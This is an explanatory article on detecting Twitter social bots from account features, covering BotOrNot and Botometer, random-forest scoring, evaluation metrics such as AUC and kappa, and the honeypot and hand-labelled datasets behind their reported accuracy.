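# Detecting social bots from account features: the methods and the evidence since 2014

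## Social bots and how a classifier scores an account

A social bot is a social media account, run at least partly by software, that posts and interacts with people. Some social bots share news or disaster information. Others push spam, inflate follower counts or make a political slogan look more popular than it is. Computer scientists have worked on detecting social bots since 2010. They have mostly studied Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) because for years it gave outsiders far more data than Facebook did.

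The best-known method describes each account by its features. A feature is one number or yes/no value that a program can compute from the account's public data, such as posts per hour. Researchers collect accounts already labelled "bot" or "human" and use them to train a classifier, a program that learns from the examples which feature values go with which label. In May 2014, Indiana University put such a classifier online as BotOrNot, a free service for scoring Twitter accounts, which it later renamed Botometer. Accuracy figures in this field have often been very high, but they mostly describe how well a classifier sorts accounts from the labelled collections. Much of the later research has been about whether the same classifier works on new kinds of bot, in later years or on another platform.

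### What counts as a social bot

Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, defined a social bot as "a computer algorithm that automatically produces content and interacts with humans" on social media, and added that it tries to emulate people and possibly to change their behaviour. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, used a broader definition that includes any account that is at least partially automated. An account that only follows other accounts, using a script, is a bot under this broader definition, but it fits the 2015 definition poorly because it produces no content.

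Neither definition gives a minimum amount of automation, and later definitions haven't either. *Exploring social bots* (2024) adopts a definition that covers any account "automated enough" to produce content or interact with others, but the definition doesn't specify how much automation is enough. Yang, Varol and colleagues, who built Botometer, conceded in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) that there is no agreed operational definition and that even experienced researchers can't classify some accounts.

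The press, and sometimes researchers, also call several other kinds of account bots. Here, a troll is a person who posts under a false identity to push a political line, often for pay and alongside colleagues. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) gives the example of the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg, which allegedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers. If people write the posts, the account is not a bot, even if its name is fake. Trolls can still look automated. *For Whom the Bell Trolls* (2018), a study of Twitter during the Brexit debate, notes that they repeat one another because they follow central instructions.

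A hacked account belongs to a real person, but an intruder controls it, with or without software. Most of its past activity came from a human. Bought followers are accounts that a vendor sells in bulk to make a customer look popular. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, put the price as low as $12 per thousand and treated them as a simple kind of bot that a classifier could catch with only 19 features. These accounts are bots when software runs them, but vendors can also hire people to follow and like by hand. Those "clickworkers" are not bots under either definition.

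Cyborgs are accounts that mix automated and human activity. Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, described a cyborg as a bot-assisted human or a human-assisted bot. Nobody has settled where the line between a cyborg and a bot lies, and this is a practical problem as well as one of definition. Ferrara and colleagues thought that feature-based systems at the time could not detect cyborgs or hacked accounts at all.

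A news feed account run entirely by software, which picks up each new headline and posts it, is clearly a bot by Cresci's test. Ferrara's group also listed simple news feeds among the harmless social bots, but these don't strictly fit the group's own definition, because a feed doesn't converse with anyone or pretend to be a person.

Suppose a shop's marketing assistant writes ten posts on Monday and a scheduling tool publishes them through the week. A literal reading of "at least partially automated" would make the shop's account a bot, which few people would accept. Under Ferrara's wording, the answer depends on whether publishing someone else's text counts as producing content. Gorwa and Guilbeault raised the same question about people who schedule posts with Tweetdeck and about organisations like the BBC, but did not answer it.

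The last case is a retired man who retweets a hundred posts a day by hand and writes nothing himself. No software is involved, so he is not a bot under any definition here. Yet Ferrara and colleagues found that bots retweet more than humans and write fewer posts of their own, so he resembles a bot on those features. A classifier that flags him is wrong, whereas its label for the shop can't be judged right or wrong until someone fixes a definition. Twitter said in a 2020 company blog post, *bot or not*, that the gradients between bot and human matter more than the binary question.

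### From public data to a verdict

Platforms could settle many of these cases better than anyone else. They hold IP addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints, which Gorwa and Guilbeault list among the data that academics cannot see. They also keep their removal systems secret, as Hays, Schutzman and colleagues point out in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), and may have reasons to misstate how many bots they host. During Elon Musk's negotiations to buy Twitter, the company put bots at under 5% of its monetizable users and Musk said the share was much higher. Outsiders could not check either claim against the company's own records. They have only public account data and labels that other outsiders produced by judging profiles by eye, buying fake followers, or setting up accounts that post gibberish and recording who follows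 them. Researchers treat those labels as the truth because nothing better is available.

An invented account can illustrate how a classifier like BotOrNot works. The account is 35 days old and has posted 4,200 times, and 90% of those posts are retweets. It follows 3,000 accounts and has 60 followers.

A bot-detection program first fetches an account's public data: its profile, its recent posts, and recent posts by others that mention it. One later version of Botometer read the latest 200 posts. The program then turns the data into feature values. For example, an account might post 120 times a day, have a retweet share of 0.9, and follow 50 accounts for each follower it has. Botometer computed more than a thousand feature values in six families: profile, friends, network, timing, content and sentiment.

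The values go to a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Training builds each tree by finding the one feature and cut-off that best separate the labelled bots from the labelled humans, splitting the accounts there, and repeating the search within each group. For example, a tree might split first at a retweet share of 0.8 and then, among the heavy retweeters, at an account age of 60 days. Our account falls into the group of new accounts that retweet heavily. If that group held 45 bots and 5 humans in the training data, the tree votes "bot".

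A single tree like this is crude, and it would flag the retired retweeter too if he had joined last month. The forest therefore contains many trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. One tree may use the ratio of accounts followed to followers. Another may use the gaps between posts and vote "human" because they are as irregular as a person's. If 83 of 100 trees vote "bot", the account's bot score is 0.83.

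The 83% is a share of votes, but Yang and colleagues found that Botometer's users commonly misread such scores as the chance that the account is a bot, or as the share of its posts written by software. In 2018 they fitted a curve that converts the raw share of votes into something closer to a probability, and began to display the result on a scale from 0 to 5. The conversion keeps accounts in the same order, so it makes the score easier to read without making the classifier any better at telling bots from people.

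Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which an account counts as a bot. Our account counts as a bot at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The forest doesn't determine the threshold, and researchers have chosen different ones. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) cites earlier Botometer studies with thresholds from 2.5 to 4 on a scale that ends at 5, and repeats its own analysis across that range in steps of 0.1. The chapter by Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, advises researchers to avoid a threshold where they can and compare whole distributions of scores instead. This works for comparing two groups of accounts, but it doesn't help a person decide whether to block a single account.

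### Measuring how often the verdict is right

Suppose a forest scores 100 labelled accounts, 20 bots and 80 humans, and suppose for simplicity that only four scores occur.

| Bot score | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 50 |

At a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags 25 accounts, of which 15 are bots. At 0.8 it flags 11, of which 9 are bots. The usual measures come out like this:

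| Measure | Definition | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged accounts that are bots | 15/25 = 0.60 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| Recall | share of bots that the classifier flags | 15/20 = 0.75 | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| False positive rate | share of humans that it flags | 10/80 = 0.125 | 2/80 = 0.025 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R): 2PR/(P + R) | 0.67 | 0.58 |
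| Accuracy | share of all accounts with the right verdict | 85/100 = 0.85 | 87/100 = 0.87 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of humans cleared | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| AUC | chance that a random bot outscores a random human | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Accuracy goes up with the stricter threshold, even though the classifier now misses more than half the bots. Humans make up most of the sample, so correctly labeling eight more of them outweighs missing six more bots. A program that called every account human would have an accuracy of 0.80 here, but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. This is why Hays and colleagues report balanced accuracy when they compare datasets with different shares of bots.

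F1 is also incomplete, because it leaves out the humans whom the classifier correctly labels as human. If the bottom row had a thousand more of them, F1 would stay at 0.67, while the false positive rate would fall below 0.01. The same classifier has lower precision in samples where bots are rarer.

AUC involves no threshold. The sample contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one bot and one human. The bot has the higher score in 1,272 of them, and the two tie in 226. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 1,385 out of 1,600, or 0.87. Guessing would produce 0.5, and 1 means that every bot outscores every human. AUC is a fair summary of how well a classifier ranks accounts, but anyone acting on the scores still needs a threshold, and AUC doesn't measure how many people will be wrongly flagged at that threshold.

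How serious it is to flag a human as a bot depends on who is using the classifier. Ferrara and colleagues called false positives the worst kind of error, arguing that a platform would rather miss a bot than suspend a real customer. When Yang and colleagues surveyed 731 visitors to the Botometer website, occasional users worried more about humans flagged as bots, while frequent users worried more about undetected bots.

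### Testing on the same dataset and on another one

All these measures need labelled accounts that were left out of training, since a forest can do very well on its training accounts. The standard solution is cross-validation. Researchers split one dataset into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Many bot-detection papers report the average as their main result.

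Cross-validation guards against plain memorising, but it can't show how a classifier will perform on accounts from somewhere else, because the test accounts were collected in the same way as the training accounts. For example, a dataset might contain spam bots that post 300 times a day and volunteers who post five times. A tree that splits at 50 posts a day will classify nearly all of them correctly in every rotation. If the same tree is applied to a dataset of bought followers, which hardly post at all, and journalists, who post 60 times a day, it will label all the bots as human and all the journalists as bots. This is far worse than guessing, and it couldn't have been predicted from the original cross-validation scores.

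A cross-dataset test (many papers say "cross-domain") runs the classifier on a dataset that supplied none of its training accounts. Real results are less extreme than the invented one but go in the same direction. Yang and colleagues report an experiment in which each random forest was trained on a single dataset and tested on the others. AUC was low for many of the pairs and below 0.5 for some. Hays and colleagues also saw balanced accuracy fall below 0.5, and suggested the same explanation as in the example, that the habits of bots and humans in one dataset were reversed in another.

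Bots often belong to a botnet, a group that one operator creates and runs for one purpose, so they resemble each other. Cresci and colleagues argue that any dataset of known bots will therefore be unrepresentative, however carefully someone collects it. A representative sample would have to include botnets that nobody has found yet.

Inconsistent labelling may also explain low cross-dataset scores. If one research team labels accounts like the shop with the scheduling tool "bot" and another labels them "human", no classifier can match both sets of labels, and a cross-dataset test will count the teams' disagreement as a classifier error. Yang and colleagues took the scores under 0.5 as a sign that some datasets may contradict each other. Researchers can't tell from a low cross-dataset score alone whether the bots changed or the labelling did.

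## BotOrNot and "The Rise of Social Bots" (2014): the six families of features

Indiana University announced BotOrNot in early May 2014 and reported an AUC of 0.95. Price (2014), in *Indiana University Computer Scientists Develop Tool for Uncovering Bot-Controlled Twitter Accounts*, quoted much of the announcement, including principal investigator Alessandro Flammini's remark that the "secret sauce" was the set of more than a thousand features. The US military and the National Science Foundation funded the research, partly out of concern about misinformation campaigns.

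At first BotOrNot was only a website, where a visitor with a Twitter account could enter a user name and get a score with some charts. People used it about 18,000 times in the first eight months. In December 2015 the team also let other people's programs use it. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, counted more than 540,000 requests in the following month, so the tool was soon scoring accounts in bulk as well as one at a time.

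The five researchers who wrote that paper also wrote *The Rise of Social Bots*, the review that gave the 2015 definition of a social bot. They posted it online in July 2014, and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, printed it two years later. The review explains why they chose features over the two other approaches then in use.

### Graphs, crowds and features

Ferrara and colleagues sorted detection systems into three classes: graph-based, crowd-sourced and feature-based. They admitted that some systems fit more than one.

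Graph-based systems use data on who is connected to whom. One adversary may run many fake accounts, which this literature calls sybils. SybilRank, a system from 2012, is based on the assumption that sybils form a dense cluster in the network, with few links to real users and many to each other, because they need many contacts to look trustworthy. SybilRank and some other systems also treat an account as legitimate if it interacts with a legitimate user.

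All of this depends on real people refusing requests from strangers, but they often accept them. The review cites an experiment in which bots sent friend requests on Facebook. More than 20% of real users accepted them indiscriminately, and more than 60% accepted if they shared at least one contact with the bot. On Twitter, connecting with strangers is one of the main uses of the site. An operator can also link bots in a pattern that resembles an ordinary community. Even without such tricks, the result depends heavily on the clustering algorithm.

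Crowd-sourced detection means paying people to look at profiles. In the study the review discusses, experts and hired workers judged accounts from Facebook and Renren, a Chinese social network. The hired workers missed more fakes over time. But when several workers judged the same profile and the majority decided, they flagged almost no real users, which is what a platform wants most. Ferrara and colleagues objected mainly on practical grounds. Checking everyone would cost too much on a site that already has hundreds of millions of users. The average worker isn't good at the task alone, so the platform still needs experts. Showing people's profiles to outside workers also raises privacy problems.

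Feature-based systems avoid the running costs of crowdsourcing, and they don't need data on the whole network, which outsiders can't get. The review's main argument for them is that behaviour is easy to express as numbers, from which a program can learn what bots and humans typically do.

The objections to the other two approaches partly apply to this one. People still have to label the training accounts for a feature-based classifier, though only once, in advance, and any labelling mistakes carry over to the classifier. And if operators can imitate the link pattern of a real community, they can imitate many features too. Ferrara and colleagues expected an arms race like the one over email spam. They also saw promise in combined systems, such as the one Renren used.

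### The six families

*The Rise of Social Bots* has a short table of the six families. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) gives the full list of features for a version of BotOrNot that uses 1,150. The program computes all of them from at most 200 recent posts by the account and 100 recent posts that mention it.

The user profile family is the simplest. The program counts the characters and digits in the account's screen name, checks whether the account still has Twitter's default picture and page design, and works out its age in days. It counts posts, retweets, replies and mentions, both in total and per hour, as well as the account's followers and friends. A friend on Twitter is an account that the user follows, and it need not follow back, as Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues explain in *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*.

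Ferrara and colleagues found that the bots in their data had longer user names and newer accounts than the humans, and that other people retweeted them less. Someone who registers thousands of accounts may have little time to customize each one, and suspensions may remove many bots before their accounts get old. The review ranks profile features among the most predictive, a claim that Varol's team later tested. Many of these features, such as the profile picture, are also easy to change. Account age is harder to fake because nobody can backdate an account, though an operator can wait for one to age or acquire an old one.

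The friends family mostly describes accounts that have interacted with the user, so its name is slightly misleading. The program makes four groups of accounts: those the user retweeted, those the user mentioned, those that retweeted the user, and those that mentioned the user. For each group, it looks at the accounts' ages, numbers of followers, friends and posts, time zones, profile description lengths and languages. Twitter limited how much data outsiders could request, and this was a way to learn about a user's contacts without downloading complete follower lists.

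If a botnet's accounts mostly retweet each other, their contacts will look alike. For example, they may all have been registered in the same month and have a few dozen followers each. A real person's contacts usually include old and new accounts, and popular and obscure ones. An operator can easily choose whom its bots retweet and mention, but has much less control over which real people respond. The two groups of accounts that retweeted or mentioned the user should therefore be harder to fake, unless the operator fills them with more of its own bots.

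For the network family, the program builds three small networks from the same posts. In the retweet and mention networks, the points are users, and each link runs in the direction information travels. In the third network, the points are hashtags, and a link joins any two that appear in the same post. The program then measures, among other things, each network's density (the share of possible links that exist) and clustering (how often two neighbours of a point are themselves linked).

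Suppose an account puts the same five hashtags on every post. All ten possible pairs occur together, so the density is 1. Another account uses ten hashtags, but only in five separate pairs, so it has 5 of 45 possible links and a density of 0.11. A bot that pushes one slogan could produce the first pattern, but so could a keen marathon runner. The operator chooses every hashtag, so this network is easy to reshape. The retweet network is harder to change because it partly depends on what other users do. These networks cover only the account's immediate surroundings, so they can't reveal a large cluster of sybils the way a graph-based system is meant to.

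Timing features describe the gaps between consecutive posts, between retweets and between mentions. A simple program posts on a schedule, while people post irregularly, with long gaps when they sleep or work and bursts during events such as a football match. Ghosh, Surachawala and Lerman (2011), in *Entropy-based Classification of 'Retweeting' Activity on Twitter*, showed that this difference can be easy to see. They measured the gaps between successive posts of each of 687 popular web links shared on Twitter in late 2010. For one Japanese advertisement, about 28% of the gaps were exactly 604 seconds, and for another advertisement, almost two-thirds were zero seconds.

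The same study also shows why regular timing doesn't prove that an account is a bot. Several stories from the technology magazine TechCrunch ended up in the automated group because many ordinary Twitter users had set up a service that posted them automatically. Ghosh and colleagues thought these people wanted to look more active than they were. A bot's operator also has complete control over when it posts, and Ferrara and colleagues reported that some bots already imitated the daily rhythm of human activity in 2014.

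Content features measure the grammar and wording of a post, regardless of its topic or truth. The program labels words by part of speech, using nine types that include verbs, nouns, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns, and records the number and proportion of each type in a post. It also counts the words in each post and measures how varied they are. A bot that fills in a template ("Save 20% on shoes today", "Save 30% on bags today") will produce nearly the same grammar every time. But a bot that copies posts from real people will have their grammar, and the review describes bots that collected material from the web to post as their own. So content features probably catch bots run by lazy operators better than those run by careful ones. They also depend on language, because a part-of-speech program built for English is of little use on Turkish posts.

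Sentiment features estimate the emotion in the text, mostly with word lists. Each word on a list has a score for how happy or pleasant it is, how exciting it is (arousal), or how much control it conveys (dominance), and the program averages the scores of the words in a post. Other features count positive and negative emoticons. An account that only advertises might be cheerful in every post, whereas most people are sometimes annoyed. Copied text defeats these features as easily as the content features, since both are computed from the same words.

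### How a few measurements become a thousand features

Most of the thousand features come from a fairly short list of measurements. Whenever a measurement produces many values, such as the gaps between posts, the program summarises them with eight statistics and uses each as a separate feature. The eight are the minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and entropy.

Entropy is the least familiar of these. For a set of gaps it is

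H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of gaps that have the i-th length, and the sum runs over all the different lengths. The result is in bits. If every gap is the same length, H is zero, because the next gap is perfectly predictable. H is largest when no two gaps are alike.

Two invented accounts each have nine posts, and so eight gaps between posts. Account A is a bot with gaps of 30, 30, 30, 60, 30, 30, 30 and 60 minutes. Account B belongs to a person and has gaps of 2, 5, 240, 11, 2, 610, 47 and 95 minutes.

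For A, six of the eight gaps are 30 minutes and two are 60. The entropy is −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75) − (0.25 × log₂ 0.25), or 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits. For B, the 2-minute gap occurs twice and the other six lengths occur once each. The repeated gap contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits and each of the others contributes 0.125 × 3 = 0.375 bits, for a total of 2.75 bits. The maximum for eight gaps is 3 bits.

| Statistic of the gaps (minutes, except the last three) | Account A | Account B |
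|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 30 | 2 |
| Maximum | 60 | 610 |
| Median | 30 | 29 |
| Mean | 37.5 | 126.5 |
| Standard deviation | 13.0 | 197.8 |
| Skewness (how lopsided the values are) | 1.15 | 1.72 |
| Kurtosis (how much weight extreme values have) | 2.33 | 4.55 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.81 | 2.75 |

The medians are almost identical, so a classifier that used only the median gap couldn't separate these accounts. The standard deviation and the entropy separate them easily. Computing all eight statistics lets training pick out the useful ones, so nobody has to guess in advance which they will be.

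Entropy has its own weaknesses. An account with three posts has two gaps, so it can't score above 1 bit even if a person runs it. The result also depends on how finely the program measures time. If it recorded A's gaps to the hundredth of a second, ordinary network delays would probably make all eight different, and the bot would get the maximum of 3 bits.

The two accounts also differ in their follower-to-friend ratios. Suppose A has 95 followers and follows 1,900 accounts, a ratio of 0.05, while B has 248 followers and follows 310, a ratio of 0.8. A low ratio is typical of a bot that follows strangers to gain followers in return, though a newcomer who mostly reads the news may have one too. The list by Varol and colleagues includes the two counts but not the ratio. A decision tree can approximate it with two cut-offs, for example by selecting accounts with more than 1,000 friends and then,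 among those, the ones with fewer than 200 followers.

In the friends family, six measurements have a distribution of values: account age, time zone, friends, followers, posts and description length. The program summarizes each distribution with eight statistics, which gives 48 features. It adds four single numbers, which are the number of languages, the entropy of language use, and the shares of contacts with a default profile and a default picture. It computes these 52 features for each of the four groups of contacts, so the family has 208 in total.

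That is exactly the number of friends features on the team's 2015 conference poster, *Bot-or-Not*, which gives a count for every family:

| Family | Features in 2015 |
|---|---|
| User profile | 56 |
| Friends | 208 |
| Network | 101 |
| Timing | 16 |
| Content | 274 |
| Sentiment | 226 |
| Total | 881 |

The 2017 list also reproduces the 56 profile features, but the rest are harder to reconstruct. A literal count of the whole list gives about 700 features instead of 1,150, so the list must leave out some repetitions. For instance, its sentiment entries add up to 113 features, exactly half the number on the poster.

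The number of features in a family is a poor guide to its importance. Timing has only 16 features on the poster because there were few kinds of gap to summarise, while sentiment has 226 because there were many word lists and emoticon counts. The features also aren't all independent. If account A's operator changed its posting schedule, most of the eight statistics in the example would change together.

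### The honeypot dataset

BotOrNot's training examples of bots were accounts that James Caverlee's group at Texas A&M University had collected. *Seven Months with the Devils* (Lee, Eoff and Caverlee, 2011) describes the method. The group set up 60 decoy accounts, or honeypots, on Twitter, ran them for seven months from the end of 2009, and recorded which accounts followed or messaged them. This gave them about 36,000 "candidate content polluters", their term for spammers, spreaders of malicious software and similar nuisances.

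Ferrara and colleagues describe the decoys' posts as gibberish, whereas MIT Technology Review's *Phony Twitter Profiles Aim to Outwit Spammers* reported that the software drew them from a collection of 120,000 real tweets. Both descriptions could be fair, since unrelated posts by thousands of different people would make little sense coming from one account. Either way, the posts had nothing to offer a human reader, so the team reasoned that anyone who followed a decoy was probably following people blindly.

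Lee's team kept 22,223 polluters after filtering, which included dropping accounts that Twitter suspended almost at once. Twitter eventually suspended about 23% of the accounts that the decoys caught, on average 18 days after they were caught. To identify the others, the team grouped the accounts by similarity and inspected the groups. They found accounts that posted the same message repeatedly, accounts that did this while tagging strangers, promoters who mixed advertising with friendly small talk, and accounts that built up a following before starting to spam.

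The humans in the dataset came from a random sample of 19,297 Twitter users. Lee's team watched these accounts for three months, then labelled 19,276 of them as legitimate because they were still active and Twitter hadn't suspended them. The BotOrNot researchers later downloaded recent posts for the accounts on both lists, and got them for about 15,000 bots and 16,000 humans. Some of the missing accounts had probably disappeared by then.

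Davis and colleagues call the 15,000 accounts "manually verified social bots", but the collection method doesn't establish that they were all bots. Lee's team had looked for pollution, which people can also produce by hand. Someone who spent all day manually promoting marketing software, and followed thousands of strangers to do it, could have ended up on the list, and BotOrNot would then have been trained to classify that person as a bot. The "human" label is no more certain, because it includes any bot that Twitter failed to suspend within three months.

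The method also limited which bots could be in the dataset, because a decoy only catches accounts that approach strangers. It would have missed a bot that only retweeted one politician. So it isn't surprising that the polluters differed most clearly from the legitimate users in whom and how many they followed. They followed an average of 2,212 accounts, against 327 for legitimate users, and followed 11.1 accounts for every follower they had, against 1.5. Some operators were already hiding the imbalance. One account that the decoys caught followed 35,230 others and had 33,315 followers, so it followed fewer accounts per follower than the invented person in the example above.

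To see whether its classifier would work on polluters that the decoys hadn't caught, Lee's team tested it on 2,833 accounts that Twitter had suspended after users reported them as spam. The classifier recognised 96.75% of them. This is better evidence than cross-validation because the accounts came from a different source. But the test set contained no legitimate users, so it measured only recall, and a program that labelled every account a polluter would have scored 100%. The reported accounts were also spammers from the same period, which made the test much easier than one on a new kind of bot.

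### The first result and its warnings

Davis and colleagues trained seven random forests on the honeypot data, one for each family and one on all the features, so the website could show a score for each family alongside the overall score. In the paper's example, an account scores 81% for its user profile but 40% for its network. The overall classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 in ten-fold cross-validation. The 2015 poster gives 0.94 for almost the same data.

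The team sometimes described its AUC loosely. The review reports "a detection accuracy above 95%" and adds that the measure is AUC, and the poster does something similar. AUC is not the share of verdicts that are correct, but a reader could easily take the figure to mean that 95% of BotOrNot's verdicts were right.

Lee's team had already done better on the larger original collection, with an AUC of 0.998 from fewer than twenty features. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the BotOrNot researchers had only the accounts they could still download. Lee's team had also checked every hour how many accounts each polluter followed, which a public website couldn't easily do, and could see the number rise and fall as the polluter followed people and then dropped them. The data a classifier has may matter more than the number of features extracted from it.

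Davis and colleagues warned that the 0.95 figure probably overestimated BotOrNot's current performance, given the age of the training data. The review similarly notes in a footnote that newer and more sophisticated bots than those of 2011 "may well yield lower accuracy". The decoys had caught their last accounts in August 2010, almost four years before BotOrNot opened to the public.

Both warnings are about age, which newer training data would help with. But if that data came from decoys, it would still contain only bots that approach strangers. A classifier may also learn the habits of the people who collected the data along with those of the bots, and Hays and colleagues later found a sign of this in the ages of the honeypot accounts. Cross-validation on the honeypot data couldn't have revealed either problem.

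Ferrara and colleagues thought this method could not detect hacked accounts or cyborgs. If an intruder takes over a ten-year-old account and posts ten advertisements, those make up only 5% of the latest 200 posts, so averages over those posts barely change. The account's age, its contacts and most of its writing still belong to the real owner. Cyborgs are hard to detect because the training data had only two labels, human and bot, so the forest had no examples of accounts that were partly both. It could give a cyborg a middling score, but an unusual human might get the same one.

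## Varol and colleagues (2017): 14 million Twitter accounts scored

In October 2015 the BotOrNot researchers began collecting new accounts for a harder test of their classifier. They expected Twitter's bots to have changed since 2010, when Lee and colleagues' decoys caught the last of the training examples, and cross-validation on the old examples couldn't show how much any changes affected the classifier's accuracy. Varol and colleagues presented the results at a conference in May 2017. Journalists and researchers have since repeated the study's estimate that 9% to 15% of Twitter accounts are bots.

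### The sample

For three months the team monitored a stream of about 10% of all public tweets. It kept accounts whose profile data suggested they posted in English, if they had posted at least 200 tweets in total, including at least 90 during the three months (about one a day). Roughly 14 million accounts qualified.

The program then computed the 1,150 features for each account. Stopping at 200 tweets per account made collection much faster, but Varol and colleagues acknowledged that it also made the features noisier. Two hundred tweets cover more than six months for an account that posts once a day, but less than two days for one that posts 120 times a day, which is hardly enough to reveal a weekly routine.

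The team called the sample large and representative. With these criteria, it hardly matters that a stream of tweets favours accounts that tweet a lot. If the stream were a random tenth of all tweets, the chance of missing all 90 of an account's tweets would be 0.9⁹⁰, or less than one in 10,000. However, Varol (2022) cautioned in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* that samples from Twitter's data service aren't statistically random, because Twitter picks the tweets by their ID numbers.

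The activity requirement matters more because it excludes people who mostly read, as well as purchased followers that hardly post. Varol pointed out that a group of bots that only follow each other and never tweet would be practically invisible to outsiders. The sample therefore represents active English-language accounts in late 2015, and the share of bots among all Twitter accounts could have been higher or lower.

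### Labelling 3,000 accounts by eye

The team needed new labels to test the classifier. It scored all 14 million accounts with a random forest trained on the honeypot data, then drew 300 accounts at random from each tenth of the score range. This covered the range evenly, from accounts rated harmless to those rated suspicious, whereas a plain random sample would have contained mostly low scorers.

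Four undergraduate volunteers helped label the 3,000 accounts by looking at their public profiles, what they posted and retweeted, and how they interacted with other users. Some cases were obvious, such as an account that retweeted another account's every post within seconds. But the team didn't think simple rules would work in general, so it gave the annotators examples of bots and humans instead of precise instructions. The annotators spent an average of 33 seconds on each account they labelled human and 37 seconds on each one they labelled a bot.

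Annotators could also answer "undecided", and the team dropped those accounts. This made the test easier, because those accounts would presumably have been hard for a classifier too. Botometer's later training data included 1,495 humans and 733 bots from this collection, about three-quarters of the original 3,000 accounts. Some of the others may have disappeared from Twitter rather than been dropped as undecided.

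At least 10% of the accounts went to more than one annotator, so the team could check how often two people gave the same answer. On average they agreed 75% of the time. That sounds fairly high, but two people who labelled accounts at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of accounts on which the two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

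Varol and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.41. An invented pair of annotators who each label 200 accounts, and each call 60 of them bots, comes out almost the same:

| | Second annotator: bot | Second annotator: human |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: bot | 35 | 25 |
| First annotator: human | 25 | 115 |

The two annotators agree on 150 of the 200 accounts, so Pₒ is 0.75. By chance they would both say "bot" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of accounts and both say "human" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so Pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is 0.17 / 0.42, or about 0.40. The table also shows that agreement differs between the two labels. When the first annotator says "human", the second agrees 82% of the time, but when the first says "bot", the second agrees only 58% of the time. Similarly, the real annotators agreed more on accounts with bot scores below 0.4 than on those above 0.8.

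The team called its kappa of 0.41 moderate, then immediately wrote that its results suggested "high confidence in the annotation process". By the usual standards, that kappa doesn't justify high confidence. The best-known scale comes from the statisticians Landis and Koch. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* explains that this scale describes values from 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate, though Landis and Koch admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary. *Antibody Response against Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, a medical review, uses a stricter scale, on which high confidence requires a kappa above 0.80.

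In the team's defence, kappa tends to be lower when one label is rarer. If the invented annotators had each called half the accounts bots and still agreed on 75%, their kappa would have been 0.5. The labels also clearly carry some information. If two annotators make mistakes independently and are each right 85% of the time, they agree on about 75% of accounts (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). Under those assumptions, roughly one label in seven is wrong. That is tolerable for training but makes it hard to measure how accurate a very good classifier is, because even a perfect one would seem to make mistakes.

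But the annotators may not have made their mistakes independently. If they all thought that a stock profile picture meant a bot, they would agree with each other and still be wrong. The classifier also uses profile pictures, so it could learn the same mistake and have its errors scored as correct. The team also compared the annotators' labels with the honeypot classifier's, counting scores above 0.5 as bots, and found 79% agreement and a kappa of 0.5. The annotators thus agreed slightly more with the classifier than with each other. That is encouraging only if both were responding to real automation, and this check can't rule out that they shared the same mistakes.

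### Four AUCs

On the honeypot data, the team compared random forests with three other standard methods. The forest did best, with an AUC of 0.95 in five-fold cross-validation. The new labels made it possible to see how the same classifier did on accounts from a different source:

| Training accounts | Test accounts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Honeypot, by cross-validation | 0.95 |
| Honeypot | Newly labelled | 0.85 |
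| Newly labelled | Newly labelled, by cross-validation | 0.89 |
| Both, merged | Both, merged, by cross-validation | 0.94 |

Only the 0.85 comes from a cross-dataset test. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 means that the classifier ranked a random human above a random bot about 15% of the time instead of 5%. Varol and colleagues attributed the drop to newer bots that the model hadn't trained on. That is probably part of the explanation, but the definition of a bot also changed. In the honeypot data, a bot was an account that had followed or messaged a decoy and remained after some filtering, whereas in the new data it was an account that looked automated to a volunteer. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this difference, and some from mistakes in the new labels.

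The test set was also unusually hard, because it had the same number of accounts from every part of the score range. The classifier matched the annotators on more than 90% of the accounts scoring below 0.4 and on more than 70% of those above 0.8, but on only 60% to 80% of those in between. When the team weighted these results by how common each score was among the 14 million accounts, overall accuracy was 86%. A program that called every account human would do about as well, with an accuracy of 85% to 91%, if 9% to 15% of the accounts were bots, as the team went on to estimate.

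Training on the new labels raised the AUC on the new accounts from 0.85 to 0.89, even though there were fewer than 3,000 of them, compared with about 31,000 honeypot accounts. The source of the training data mattered more here than the amount. Part of the gain could come from the classifier learning the annotators' habits, which would help only on these accounts.

Varol and colleagues concluded from the 0.94 on the merged data that retraining had achieved high accuracy on both simple and sophisticated bots. But the classifier was trained and tested only on accounts from the same two collections, so the 0.94 doesn't measure how well it would detect bots from outside them.

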